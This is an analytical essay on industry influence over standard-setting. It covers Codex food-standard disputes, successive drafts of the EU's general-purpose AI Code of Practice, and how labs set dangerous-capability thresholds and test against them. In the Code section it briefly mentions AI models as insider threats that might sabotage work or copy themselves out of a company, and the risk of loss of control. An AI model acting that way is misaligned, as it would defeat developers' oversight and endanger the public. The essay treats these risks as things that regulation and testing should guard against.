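Trade bodies welcomed the outcome. NutraIngredients' *Industry responds to revised standards for follow-up formula* (2023) quotes the president of Specialised Nutrition Europe, who called the "strict global standard" good news, and BSNA (2023), a British trade association, also praised it. They may have been content with the compromises, expected strict rules to burden their competitors more, or just wanted good publicity, but praise after the event is poor evidence for any of these.

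The text matters beyond Codex because national regulators use it. In 2026, FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, was considering whether to keep its own composition rules for toddler formula or align them with the Codex standard (FSANZ 2026).

### Front-of-pack labels

The dispute over front-of-package nutrition labels was about what kind of message governments should require. Chile requires warnings such as "high in sugar", while other countries use star ratings or traffic-light colours. Costa Rica gave the labelling committee a paper on what these differences cost exporters, and consumer groups wanted Codex to support governments that used warnings.

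Industry bodies and consumer groups both said they wanted to inform shoppers. The Institute of Food Technologists asked for "constructive nutritional help, not warnings", and other industry bodies wanted labels to count vitamins and fibre in a product's favour. Consumer groups answered that praising the fibre in a sugary cereal makes the whole product look healthy, and that companies would not voluntarily put warnings on their own food.

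According to Boatwright and colleagues, 12 countries wanted the guidelines to include warnings and 14, counting the European Union, did not. The official papers do not list the countries in each group, so nobody can use them to check whether the 14 had more company delegates than the 12.

The guidelines that the committee finished in 2021 neither endorse warnings nor rule them out. They allow symbols, graphics and text about a food's nutrients or its overall nutritional value, and they require "scientifically valid consumer research". Industry got the broad wording it had asked for, but not a rule against warnings. Vague wording favours whoever benefits from the existing situation in each country. Chile can keep its warnings, but a government that is still deciding whether to adopt them gets less support from Codex than the consumer groups wanted.

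The guidelines exclude infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes, which suited both sides. ISDI wanted exemptions because it thought the labels would discriminate against specialised foods. The International Baby Food Action Network also wanted formula excluded, because it feared that companies would use favourable labels to promote it. Comparing ISDI's request with the final text would show a perfect match, but the committee could have reached the same result without ISDI.

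Thow, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, interviewed 28 people about the Codex process. All the public health interviewees thought industry had a strong influence on Codex. The national officials who handle Codex business said company representatives in their delegations did not influence decisions. Each group had reasons for its view. Everyone the researchers invited from industry declined or did not reply. The interviews ended in April 2018, three years before the committee finished the guidelines, so they cannot explain the final wording.

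Weak guidance has not so far stopped governments from acting, though some interviewees feared it would leave them less room to do so. In *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*, Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025) count at least 40 countries with front-of-pack labelling systems by mid-2025 and report that mandatory warnings are becoming more common. They also report that industry and its allies have used legal and trade threats against governments that introduce such labels. Clearer support from Codex might have made those threats easier to resist.

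### The votes on hormones and ractopamine

Codex settled both of those disputes by consensus, so no vote count shows how close they were. Two other disputes, over drugs for livestock, went to a vote. In 1995 the Commission adopted standards for growth hormones in beef cattle by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. In 2012 it adopted residue limits for ractopamine, which makes pigs and cattle grow leaner meat, by 69 votes to 67, again with 7 abstentions.

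The margins were so small that almost any influence could have been decisive. If one delegation had switched from supporting the ractopamine limits to opposing them, the vote would have been tied at 68 and the limits would have failed. Two such switches would have defeated the hormone standards. A company adviser could have decided either vote, but so could a diplomat's phone call or a minister's change of mind.

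The drugs' manufacturers stood to gain from both decisions, which supports the view that industry shaped them, but there is an equally strong case that exporting states did. The United States wanted to sell beef from treated cattle to Europe, which had banned the hormones, and meat exporters such as Brazil and Canada also supported the ractopamine limits. JECFA had found the residues safe at the proposed levels, so a government with no commercial interest could have voted yes on scientific grounds alone.

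Opponents had mixed motives too. Many Europeans objected to using drugs to make healthy animals grow faster, whether or not the residues harmed people who ate the meat. Toxicology cannot settle that dispute over values. But the European ban also kept out competing beef, and China, which opposed the ractopamine limits, had the world's largest pig industry. Each side's position therefore benefited some producers.

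These explanations predict different voting patterns. If exporters' power decided the result, countries that export meat or depend on trade with the United States should have voted yes. If values decided it, each country's vote should match its own laws and public opinion. If industry power affected it, countries with company delegates should have voted yes more often than countries with similar trade and domestic laws but no such delegates. Both ballots were secret, however, so researchers cannot test these predictions against the votes themselves.

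The Codex Commission voted against adopting the hormone standards in 1991, when JECFA had already assessed the hormones. Between that vote and the second one, the new WTO agreements gave Codex standards more weight in trade disputes, so exporting governments and companies both had a stronger reason to win. The change between the votes is good evidence that commercial stakes affect Codex decisions, but we can't use it to separate the companies' influence from that of the governments that shared their aims.

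### What the Codex studies can't settle

These cases suggest that industry's success varied by issue, and that it did better on terms and exceptions than on headline limits. No published study appears to isolate the effect of industry seats on how strict a Codex standard becomes.

The best statistical clue is the 31-point gap on cross-promotion between delegations with and without an industry member, but that comparison covers only 41 countries. If industry delegates had been assigned to these countries at random, a gap at least that large would still have appeared about 6% of the time. Their placement also wasn't random, since exporting countries attract more of them.

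Boatwright and colleagues labelled each position as commercial or pro-health according to the arguments its supporters used. This is a sensible way to describe a debate, but it can't show that commercial interests caused the arguments. Uruguay appears on both sides of the dispute over warnings.

Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the labelling study by Boatwright and colleagues as part of wider work on ultra-processed foods, and WHO funded the main study of the formula negotiation while taking part in the dispute. Readers who check the sponsors of industry research should check these sponsors too, though the funding doesn't discredit the findings.

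More studies of the same negotiation would not solve the problem, because they would still cover only one negotiation with one final text. Silva, de Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, and Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, also examined the formula review. Russ and colleagues collected governments' interventions at the WTO from 1995 to 2019 and used the language in them to guide a search for positions in the Codex talks. This method helps show where an argument came from, and it could show that a government held a view before any company delegate joined its delegation.

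A better design would follow the same countries before and after a change in who represents them. Suppose ten governments stop sending company staff to Codex and twenty similar governments continue. Two readers score every written comment for strictness without knowing which country wrote it. If the ten governments ask for the stricter option on 40% of issues before the change and 55% after it, while the twenty go from 42% to 47%, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points (15 minus 5). The weakness is that a government might remove its company delegates because a health minister had taken charge, and the minister might have changed the government's positions anyway.

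A lottery would avoid that. The Codex Trust Fund, which helps poorer countries take part, raised only $18 million of the $40 million it sought in its first twelve years. If it cannot pay for everyone, it could choose at random which eligible countries receive money for an extra health official. Researchers could then compare the positions of countries that won and lost the lottery. This would measure the effect of adding a health official, though, which might differ from the effect of removing a company adviser.

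To measure how industry access affects the standards themselves, Codex would have to vary that access from one text to another. It could randomly choose which electronic working groups admit companies from the start and which let them comment only after the first draft. Reviewers who did not know which groups had admitted companies from the start would score the strictness of the adopted texts against an independent risk assessment. Codex would need dozens of groups to detect a small or moderate effect, and because texts can take years to finish, the experiment might take a decade. Companies could still reach the drafters through national delegations, so the rule would also have to cover company staff in those delegations.

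## Comparing successive drafts of the EU's rules for frontier AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented case of frontier labs helping to draft rules for their own models. The drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025 and explained many of their changes in writing. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default way to show that a model complies with the AI Act.

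The Code is European rather than international, but it matters elsewhere because the AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The drafters also expected harmonised standards to eventually replace the Code. A lab that has arranged its testing to satisfy the Code will probably defend the same approach when an international committee takes up the subject.

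### Who wrote the Code and who could reach the writers

The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs, nine of whom wrote the safety chapter. It selected them partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests, and gave them legal advice and organisational support. One of the nine, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. Codex tries to keep risk assessment separate from rule-writing. There may be too few independent experts on frontier AI to do the same, but the overlap meant that a lab that disagreed with Bengio about the risks also had to deal with him over the rules.

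The drafters received 427 submissions before they started writing, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model developers could also meet the chairs in separate workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), which Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaigners LobbyControl wrote from interviews and leaked papers, describes how much this access helped them. Nearly 400 organisations took part, and just over 30 of them were invited to the developers' workshops. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. This was true by number of organisations, of which developers made up about 8%.

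The other participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. They could speak only if they had a slot, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Campaigners got their own workshop after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council, one of the participants, called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry in its statement *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

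There was good reason to hold the developers' workshops, since a drafter who wants to know whether a test is practical has to ask someone who runs such tests. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the AI Office never circulated the minutes, despite committing to do so. If a lab exaggerated the cost of a test, no outside expert had the chance to correct it.

The AI Office also hired three outside firms to help run the process. One, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. Whoever summarises several hundred submissions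 can influence what the drafters notice, but nobody has published evidence that these summaries favoured the labs.

Access may have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at this stage. The chairs were then working on the final version in private.

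### What changed from draft to draft

The comparison below starts with the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the experts wrote in a few weeks and described as light in detail. It then covers the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final rules.

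| Item | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every lab must assess | Six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Five: automated AI research becomes part of loss of oversight | Four: discrimination becomes optional | The same four, plus a structured search for others |
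| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the lab cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to judge | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the lab cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Acceptable risk | Lab sets its own tiers, one of them intolerable | Lab sets its own tiers, on a common scale where possible | Lab sets its own measurable tiers; no common scale | Lab sets its own measurable tiers |
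| Incident reporting | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents; near-misses optional | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Serious incidents, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Security | In proportion to the risk; no fixed level | A fixed level, with a list of measures | The same level; lab chooses the measures | Lab defines its own goal, which must cover insiders and non-state attackers |
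| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, but a shorter "model card" may replace a report | What the public needs to know to assess and reduce the risks | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks |

The fixed level in the security row is SL3, the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A developer at SL3 can stop well-resourced criminals from stealing a model, but not a determined state.

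The safety part had 17 main headings in the first draft, 19 in the second, 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. Much of the drop came from merging headings, so counting commitments would overstate how much was removed.

The publication requirements became looser in almost every draft. The first draft required a lab to publish its full framework and reports, with redactions allowed. The final text requires only summaries, which a lab can omit for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The drafters also dropped a rule that the report a lab sends to the AI Office must be the same one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents had warned that this rule would lead company lawyers to insist on approving any internal research into risks. That is plausible, but without the rule a lab can keep a more candid version for internal use.

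Other parts became stricter. The first draft let labs decide what counted as "sufficient" testing, while the final text requires outside evaluators, with specified exceptions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the third draft considerably diluted since the first but noted that it made external assessment harder to avoid. The third draft also told labs to treat their own models as potential insider threats that might sabotage work or copy themselves out of the company. The first two drafts set no deadlines for reporting incidents, but the final text gives labs two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

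Some changes were later reversed. The first two drafts required labs to reassess models in use at least every six months. The third replaced this with more flexible triggers, to avoid "unnecessary work". The final text restored the six-month cycle for each lab's most capable models.

A comparison of the first draft with the final text on the five parts of strictness might give −1 for scope, because labs no longer have to assess the risk of discrimination, and +1 for independent checking. The limit on risk and the consequences of exceeding it would score 0, because the lab sets both in either version. The evidence required is harder to score, because the final text describes the testing in more detail but the public sees less of it. If that also scores 0, the total is 0, even though people worried about biological weapons gained a firmer outside check and those worried about discrimination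 lost a compulsory assessment.

Every draft left it to the lab to decide how dangerous a model could be before the lab had to hold it back. Comparing the drafts therefore can't show whether industry kept the drafters from proposing an external limit. Before the drafting began, the labs had published safety frameworks in which they set their own limits, and the drafters drew on industry practice. This is consistent with a worry that some specialists raised in interviews with Wei and colleagues, that the labs' own policies would become the model for regulation. The drafters may also have left out a common limit because no one knew how to set one.

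### What the companies and campaigners asked for

Meta wrote in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. In papers they gave to member states, Google and Microsoft complained, like Meta, that the Code went beyond the AI Act, and asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not quote any lobbying paper from either. The documentary record therefore mostly covers large technology companies that also sell many other things.

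*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, contains more detailed requests. The table also includes a complaint by industry bodies about the third draft, as reported by the law firm Slaughter and May.

| Request | Who made it | What happened | Score for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make discrimination optional | Google and Microsoft | Optional from the third draft on | Win |
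| Drop targets for engineering hours | Unsigned paper | The third draft had no numerical targets | Win |
| Prescribe fewer security measures | Unsigned paper | Labs choose their own measures | Win |
| End six-monthly reviews of safety frameworks | Unsigned paper | Yearly reviews in the final text | Split |
| Assess the model alone, not products built on it | Unsigned paper | The third draft still required tests to consider foreseeable products | Loss |
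| Do not require open access for outside evaluators after release | Unsigned paper | Labs must still give evaluators free access to models on the market | Loss |
| Lighten outside assessment before release | Industry bodies | Still required, with exceptions | Loss |

Industry won a larger share of its requests here than in the Codex talks on follow-up formula, where it won one in ten. The two rates are not really comparable, because this list contains only requests that someone leaked or filed publicly, and a lab could have made others in a workshop.

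Campaigners wanted the rules to require assessment of risks to fundamental rights, privacy and children, as well as outside testing. They got much of what they wanted on testing but lost most of what they wanted on risk assessment. Companies did not all agree. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025) to two of the risk categories that the third draft kept. It also objected to the reduced transparency, which it thought would hurt smaller companies.

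### Did lobbying weaken the Code?

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that large technology companies successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code. Its best example is a change to the Code's treatment of discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked for the change, campaigners opposed it, and the next draft included it. This is better evidence than most studies of Codex offer, but there are other explanations for the change.

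The AI Act itself is one possible reason for the change in how the third draft treats discrimination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model that screens job applications can discriminate as badly as a strong one, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, one of the Act's recitals mentions bias and discrimination, and the drafters had listed discrimination in two earlier drafts under the same law. They may have read the law more carefully for the third draft, either on their own or because companies persuaded them to. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told the Commission of their "great concern" about the change, which suggests that at least some of the legislators had meant the Act to cover such risks.

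Practical problems explain the loss of the numerical targets better than industry influence does. The second draft set labs a target of spending 75% as many engineering hours on bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities as on their largest non-safety project. If that project took 40,000 hours, the target would be 30,000. A lab that automated its tests and got the same results in 10,000 hours would miss the target, but it could meet it by wasting another 20,000. The drafters removed most of these targets because labs could game them. The unsigned industry paper had also asked for their removal, but an independent engineer might well have given the same advice.

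Governments also pressed for a lighter Code. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a month before the third draft, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. At the same summit, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that it would create no "extra burden". Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had written a letter opposing the Code. The letter became public in late April, after the third draft, so it is more likely to have affected the final text than the decision on discrimination. As with hormones in beef, it is hard to separate a government's pressure from that of the companies it is helping.

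The Commission also needed the companies' signatures, and one campaigner thought officials would give them "enough to get them to sign". The labs therefore had leverage similar to that of the laxest bloc under consensus, which can hold out for its own figure. Their threat was weaker, though, because a lab that refuses to sign still has to obey the AI Act and must find another way to show that it does.

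The drafters' own notes are the best evidence of influence. The safety part of the second draft has 19 boxes explaining changes, and four of them attribute a concern to model providers. The providers had said that publishing reports was too burdensome, that strict rules on outside assessment were premature, that standards for estimating computing power were unclear, and that sending reports to the AI Office before release might become a system of prior approval. All four changes at least partly favored the providers. Other groups wanted stricter rules on outside assessment, but the drafters limited it to certain cases, though the third draft made it harder to avoid than the second had.

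Love's study of US rules found that officials often cite a comment without changing anything, but in this case the EU text also changed. In the first draft, a lab had to send its report before it decided to release a model. In the second, it could send the report on the day of release, too late for the AI Office to raise a problem beforehand. The providers had a legal argument, since the AI Act doesn't require approval before release, but the AI Office could have read a report early without having the power to approve the model.

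The third draft's notes are less useful because they usually cite "stakeholder feedback" without naming a group. Both the comments and the reasons for changes are harder to trace for the last round, between March and July.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Corporate Europe Observatory's: developers obtained several specific changes, some of which left the public with less information or protection. It does not establish that the Code as a whole became much weaker, since the provisions on outside testing and incident reporting were firmer in the final text than in the first draft. Corporate Europe Observatory also published its report in April 2025, more than two months before the final text.

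### Signing and enforcement

By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which implies that it objected more to the chapters on transparency and copyright. A non-profit participant gave Corporate Europe Observatory a similar account of the lobbying, saying that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

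A company's signature on the EU's Code of Practice is weak evidence that the rules are lax. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. A lab might accept rules it disliked to get those benefits. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't prove that the Code is strict either, because Meta objected to earlier versions that differed a good deal from the final one.

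The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Four months is too short to judge how it will use these powers. Labs can avoid outside evaluation by saying that a new model is similar to an older, safe one, and how often they do so is worth watching. The drafters introduced a version of this idea in the third draft and warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole".

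### Delay

An audit of how strict the rules are should record start dates as well as wording, because a rule requires nothing until it takes effect. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared ten weeks late, on 10 July. The delay didn't postpone the labs' duties, but it left them only three weeks to study the final text before those duties began.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses have slipped much further. JTC 21 missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the supporting standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work. They let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to go straight to publication, without a second vote, if national bodies approved it at the consultation stage. These steps save months, but they remove a chance to object and make the small group's membership more important.

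In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus package. It argued that companies could not be expected to comply before the standards were ready. Gardhouse and colleagues record that the Council gave its final approval in June 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a delay of 12 months.

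In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the model developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. In its letter, the US Mission also pushed for a pause. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Digital Omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by large technology companies. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page presents this claim alongside the companies' responses.

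The companies got only part of what they requested. They asked for a two-year postponement and got a shorter one, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the frontier labs most wanted to lighten, started on time. The postponement mainly helps companies that build or use high-risk systems, and many of those companies are European firms with no frontier model.

Because the standards were late, the Commission had a reason to postpone that did not depend on lobbying. It is less clear why they were late. The subject was new and the original timetable was short, but the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also held up the work. Some insiders suspected that large companies welcomed that dispute. Testing this suspicion would require a dated record of who objected to each draft and how long each objection delayed the work, which JTC 21's confidentiality rules make hard for an outsider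 to assemble.

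## Setting benchmarks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The EU's Code of Practice lets each lab set its own risk tiers, so the Code's strictness depends on the capability thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks.

### From company policy to public rule

METR proposed AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. The companies agreed to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, but the Seoul commitments contain no thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds.

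The threshold for biological weapons shows how a lab's wording can change on its way into public rules. In May 2025, Anthropic's version was whether a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers had to compare what such people could do with the model with what they could do using the online resources available in 2023.

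That month, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared Anthropic's wording with that of five other member companies and derived a consensus threshold from them, after discussions that also included academics and officials. A model meets this threshold if it significantly enables people with "limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with "other available resources".

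The threshold still includes the word "significantly", which the Frontier Model Forum admits nobody has defined, so each developer has to use its own judgement. It no longer includes the 2023 baseline. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure 5% of the time with the tools of a few years ago, 16% of the time with everything available today, including rival labs' models, and 20% of the time with a new model. The new model makes them four times as successful as they were with the old tools, but only 1.25 times as successful as they are with today's. With a moving baseline, a series of small steps could take novices from 5% to 50% without any one model crossing the threshold. The Forum recognises this problem in its brief but says that a fixed year may become too rigid, and it leaves the question open.

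The consensus threshold also has milder consequences than some of the policies it draws on. The brief says the threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessments or safeguards, whereas OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model at its "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

Later public rules left out the wording of the thresholds. Under the Code of Practice, a lab's tiers must refer to capabilities, be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic has reworded its own threshold.

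| Text | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as the Forum gave it in May 2025 | People with a basic science background | Obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Forum consensus, May 2025 | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | Other available resources |
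| Code of Practice, July 2025 | The lab decides | The lab decides | The lab decides |
| SB 53, 2025 | The lab decides | The lab decides | The lab decides |
| Anthropic, version 3.2, April 2026 | People with a basic technical background | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None in the threshold itself |

Read literally, Anthropic's newer text is narrower. A model that helped someone obtain a weapon but not deploy it would cross the first threshold in the table but not the last. The newer text also excludes weapons too small to cause a catastrophe.

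Labs are also taking their shared positions to standards bodies. When NIST was preparing a draft standard on AI testing, *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, offered the agency the expertise of the Forum's members and the consensus they had already reached. The Forum's director endorsed the new INCITS project on frontier AI risk in ANSI's announcement, which also named him as moderator of a July 2026 conference session on the subject.

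SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the committee considered it in April 2026, at a meeting with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. Its editor, James Gealy, is from the non-profit SaferAI, not a lab, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. But MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, is contributing to the part on what makes a good benchmark. It says two other ISO/IEC standards already cite its benchmarks as examples.

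### Which dangers count, and in what terms

A lab first has to choose which dangers will have a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework said that cyberattacks could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the category without settling the question, as Anterola and colleagues point out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their cyberattack categories. Two months later, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic still applied a safeguard by not releasing the model to the public, but it made that decision at the time, and no published threshold had committed it to do so.

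A lab's list may also omit some dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found that none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. The Code of Practice is stricter on this point because it calls for a structured search for other risks.

Companies also choose whether to define thresholds in words or numbers. Eight of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, meaning they contained little or nothing measurable. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company they ranked third. However, they published the reasons for every score, and their finding on quantitative thresholds is easy to check against the frameworks. A 2025 update to the *International AI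 Safety Report* also found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their effects in the world.

xAI's case shows why a company might prefer words. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the draft's limits. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits, and it describes quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize". xAI may have had technical reasons to drop them, but had it kept them, anyone could have seen that its current model had crossed one.

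Some texts quantify the harm instead of the capability. California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. xAI uses similar figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's threshold is therefore at least 40 times California's in casualties and at least 200 times in money.

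Using a threshold for harm can also lead to a different decision from using a threshold for capability. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The annual harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If giving access only to vetted customers cuts the added harm by 90%, the model adds $20 million. Under a limit of $50 million in added harm, the lab could offer the model to vetted customers but not to everyone, even though its capability is the same in both cases.

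This approach makes the assumptions visible but not reliable. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a capable model open to the public might add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, far above the $1 billion reference figure they borrow from SB 53. Even if defenders using AI stopped all the additional low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. But the calculation starts from an estimate of global cybercrime ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves. They also compare a yearly total with a legal limit that applies to a single incident. They could not propose a usable figure for biological weapons because there are almost no sophisticated attacks to learn from. Outsiders who write a threshold without the labs face the same lack of evidence.

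### Standards that set no level

Most technical standards describe how to measure something without specifying how much of it is acceptable. The European standard on accuracy names metrics and gives guidance on methods. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it does not specify a benchmark, or the score at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Under the Code of Practice, providers can similarly choose evaluation methods they consider "appropriate" and are expected to justify the choice.

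ISO's general standards on risk management have the same gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares them with the frameworks of five large developers. Under the ISO standards, an organisation should justify its limits and relate them to the severity and likelihood of harm, but the standards were not written for frontier AI. The developers' frameworks contain limits for frontier AI but often don't explain why the company chose them. A company could satisfy both the ISO standards and its own framework by keeping its existing limits and adding a paragraph to justify them.

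There are good reasons for ISO/IEC 42119-8 to leave out an acceptable level. An error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations would be far too high for a medical device, and a number fixed in 2026 may be meaningless by 2028. The standard could still do a lot of good by making two labs' results comparable. But it would not protect anyone from a careless lab if each lab chose its own limit, just as a standard for measuring pesticide in food would not protect anyone from a careless farmer if each farmer chose the limit.

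### Tasks, effort and the pass mark

Even when a threshold is a number, a lab's choice of testing method can affect whether a model crosses it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks related to biological weapons, and a lab tests a new model on it in two ways. In light testing, the model has its usual safeguards on and gets one attempt at each task, and it solves 30. In thorough testing, specialists switch off its refusals, give it software tools and allow ten attempts at each task, and it solves 45.

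| Pass mark | Light testing: 30% | Thorough testing: 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Crossed | Crossed |
| 40% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 50% | Not crossed | Not crossed |

At a pass mark of 40%, the result depends on how much effort the testers make. A lab could defend light testing on the grounds that it reflects what an ordinary user gets. Thorough testing is closer to what a determined attacker might achieve, and it allows for the better techniques that users tend to discover after release. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks addressed how to draw out a model's full ability, so a company can set a threshold without saying how thoroughly it will test.

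The verdict also depends on which tasks count. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks test knowledge and 40 test practical laboratory skill.

| Tasks counted | Light testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 solved (30%) | 45 solved (45%) |
| The 60 knowledge tasks | 27 solved (45%) | 39 solved (65%) |
| The 40 practical tasks | 3 solved (7.5%) | 6 solved (15%) |

One expert might argue that only practical skill matters, since textbooks already contain the knowledge. The model would then be below all three pass marks, however hard the testers try. Another might argue that novices lack knowledge most, in which case the model would be above all three under thorough testing.

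Test results also vary by chance, so the burden of proof can make a 50% pass mark stricter than a 40% one. If the lab repeated the thorough test with 100 new tasks of the same kind, a model with a true rate of 45% would usually solve between 35 and 55 of them. A rule requiring the lab to show that its model is safely below a 50% mark would treat this model as having crossed it, because a rate of 55% is still plausible. But a rule requiring someone to prove that the model is above a 40% mark would let it through, because 35% is plausible too.

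Anthropic has run trials comparing the scores of people who planned a weapon with a model's help and people who planned one without it. The mark it set in advance was a ratio of 2, meaning that people with the model scored twice as high. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. Anterola and colleagues warn that the trials were small and that Anthropic reported the ratios without margins of error, so 1.97 may not differ meaningfully from 2 or from 1.82. Anthropic had already applied the safeguards for its lower biological threshold to Opus 4 as a precaution, and it kept them for Opus 4.5. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Both companies chose the stricter option of putting the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe.

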